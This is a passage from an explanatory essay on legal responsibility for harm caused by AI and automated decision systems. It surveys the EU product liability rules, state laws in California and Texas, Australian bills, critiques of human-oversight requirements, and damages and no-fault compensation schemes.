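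The directive also makes it easier to prove a case against a company that holds all the evidence. If a claimant shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose its evidence, and must presume a defect if the company doesn't. A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. DataGuidance, a legal information service, notes that the claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. The company can rebut these presumptions. English criminal courts did almost the reverse in the Horizon cases by presuming that the computer was right.

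It is harder to say when a neural network is defective. The test is whether a product provides the safety people are entitled to expect. A network that misses one cancer in nine may still do better than the average radiologist, so a single missed cancer would not obviously prove a defect. But courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage has failed to do so. A patient would have a stronger case if the maker had known the network did badly on her hospital's scanners and had not warned the hospital.

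A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge while the product was under the manufacturer's control. A company might argue this about a shortcut hidden in a network's weights, which would partly reopen the responsibility gap. But the defence depends only on what people could have known, so it should fail if testing the network on another hospital's images would have exposed the shortcut. States may also limit the defence. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

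The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover a lost benefit or a wrongful conviction as such. The European Commission proposed a companion law to help people bring fault-based claims over AI, but withdrew it in 2025. People who suffer other kinds of harm must therefore rely mostly on national law.

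Even injured people may have to wait if their country is slow to write the directive into national law, because claimants generally can't use a directive directly against a private company. Reed Smith found that, less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished this step, and five countries had made no known public progress.

### American states and Australia

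The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions, so the rules depend largely on the state. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the simplest version of the responsibility-gap argument as a defence, but defendants can still make more careful arguments, such as that they could not have foreseen the harm or that someone else was partly at fault.

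Under another California law, in force since 2025, a health insurer can refuse to pay for a treatment as medically unnecessary only if a doctor or other qualified professional has made that judgement. From January 2027, state privacy rules will place further duties on businesses that use technology to replace human judgement in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. The rules will not apply if a person makes the decision and does more than approve each output. That person must consider other relevant information, be able to interpret the output and have the authority to change the result.

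Texas has a narrower law, also in force since January 2026. It prohibits companies from developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and an unequal effect alone does not prove intent. A network can learn a discriminatory pattern that nobody intended, so this law may miss much of the harm that learned systems cause.

Australian laws that authorise automated decisions typically treat a nominated person, such as a minister or the head of a department, as having made them, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026). A claimant therefore knows whose decision she can challenge, but that person may never have heard of her case.

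A bill from independent MP Kate Chaney would go further. According to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require human oversight of high-risk decisions, including the power to override the system. A machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) adds that agencies would have to assess risks before automating a decision, and generally could not automate discretionary judgements. The bill would also create a public register of systems and allow the Commonwealth Ombudsman to audit them. Chaney introduced it on 7 September 2026 without government sponsorship. Tin Tức reported in November that the House of Representatives was still considering it.

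iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Attorney-General is leading the government's own work on a framework for federal agencies. However, a separate disability bill would let computer systems exercise discretion and make evaluative judgements, which Chaney's bill would generally prevent.

A government review has also suggested a new criminal offence, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A company would commit the offence if its AI model did something harmful and it had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent this. Prosecutors would examine what the company did beforehand, and might not have to show that anyone predicted the particular act.

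### Whether requiring a human protects anyone

Many of these laws depend on a person checking or overriding the system. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 such policies in 2022 and argued that people often can't do the checking expected of them, and that the policies can therefore make things worse. An agency may adopt a flawed system on the grounds that a person will catch its errors, then blame that person when she doesn't, in which case the law would in effect be creating Elish's crumple zones.

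The experiments on reviewers strongly support Green's objection. He proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's proposal. An agency that could not show that its reviewers caught enough errors would have to change the oversight or drop the algorithm.

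Removing people from a decision can be worse than keeping them involved. Australian assessors could not override the tool that decided how much home care older people received. iTnews reports that there were 834 requests for internal review of the tool's decisions, and that some people whose health had declined received lower levels of support after reassessment. By July 2026 the Senate had passed a bill to make the tool support assessors' judgement instead of replacing it. In The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, Chaney complains that a later fix applies only to results that are "clearly incorrect".

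Green's evidence also applies less to appeals than to routine checks. A reviewer who approves hundreds of outputs a day usually has only the information the system used. An official who hears an appeal may also see a payslip or a doctor's letter, and the claimant has a strong reason to point out the mistake. Article 22's right to contest a decision is therefore worth keeping even if routine human approval adds little. But appeals help only the people who make them, and many of Robodebt's victims paid without appealing, so an agency would also need to check a random sample of unchallenged decisions.

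### Whether payment can replace blame

If it is often unclear who deserves blame, the law could make the company or agency that runs a system pay for its errors. Victims would not have to prove fault, and the company would have a reason to prevent harm. Suppose a flaw in a network injures 30 patients a year, each of whom loses £100,000, and that correcting it would cost £2 million a year. A company that had to pay for every injury would correct the flaw, because spending the £2 million would save it £3 million in compensation.

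This works only if victims get paid. If only ten of the 30 make successful claims, the flaw costs the company £1 million a year, and leaving it alone is cheaper. In 1998 the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell proposed that courts correct for this by multiplying the damages by 1/p, where p is the chance that the company has to pay for an injury. Here p is one third, so each successful claimant would receive £300,000 and the company would again face a bill of £3 million.

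People who think damages above the victim's loss are meant to punish will judge them by how badly the defendant behaved. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation, which supports Tesla's appeal, argues that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve the $200 million award. If that is true, it is a good objection to the award as punishment, but it does not answer Polinsky and Shavell, who think the award should depend on how often Tesla would otherwise escape paying for harm it caused.

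For decades, New Zealand's public accident scheme has compensated patients injured by medical treatment, whether or not anyone was at fault. In return, patients generally can't sue for those losses. A separate commissioner investigates complaints about care. A similar system could suit a hospital that uses a well-tested neural network, because an injured patient could receive compensation and an explanation without anyone having to prove that a radiologist was careless.

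Compensation is a poorer substitute for blame when someone knew about the problem. The government paid the compensation for Horizon, so taxpayers bore the cost and the people who had hidden the faults did not. Money also cannot give back years in prison or correct a wrongly declared election. And if an agency can pay for its errors out of public funds, officials who ignored warnings may have little reason to act differently next time.

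Blame is fairer and more useful if an organisation decides beforehand who could deserve it. A hospital or ministry could name the official who approves each system, give her the test results and complaints, and let her switch the system off. She could not predict every error, but she would know the expected error rate and could act if the actual rate rose above it. If she ignored the warnings, she could fairly be blamed, because she had the control and foresight that blame requires. If she acted carefully, neither she nor the operator would deserve blame, but the organisation would still owe the victim an explanation and compensation.
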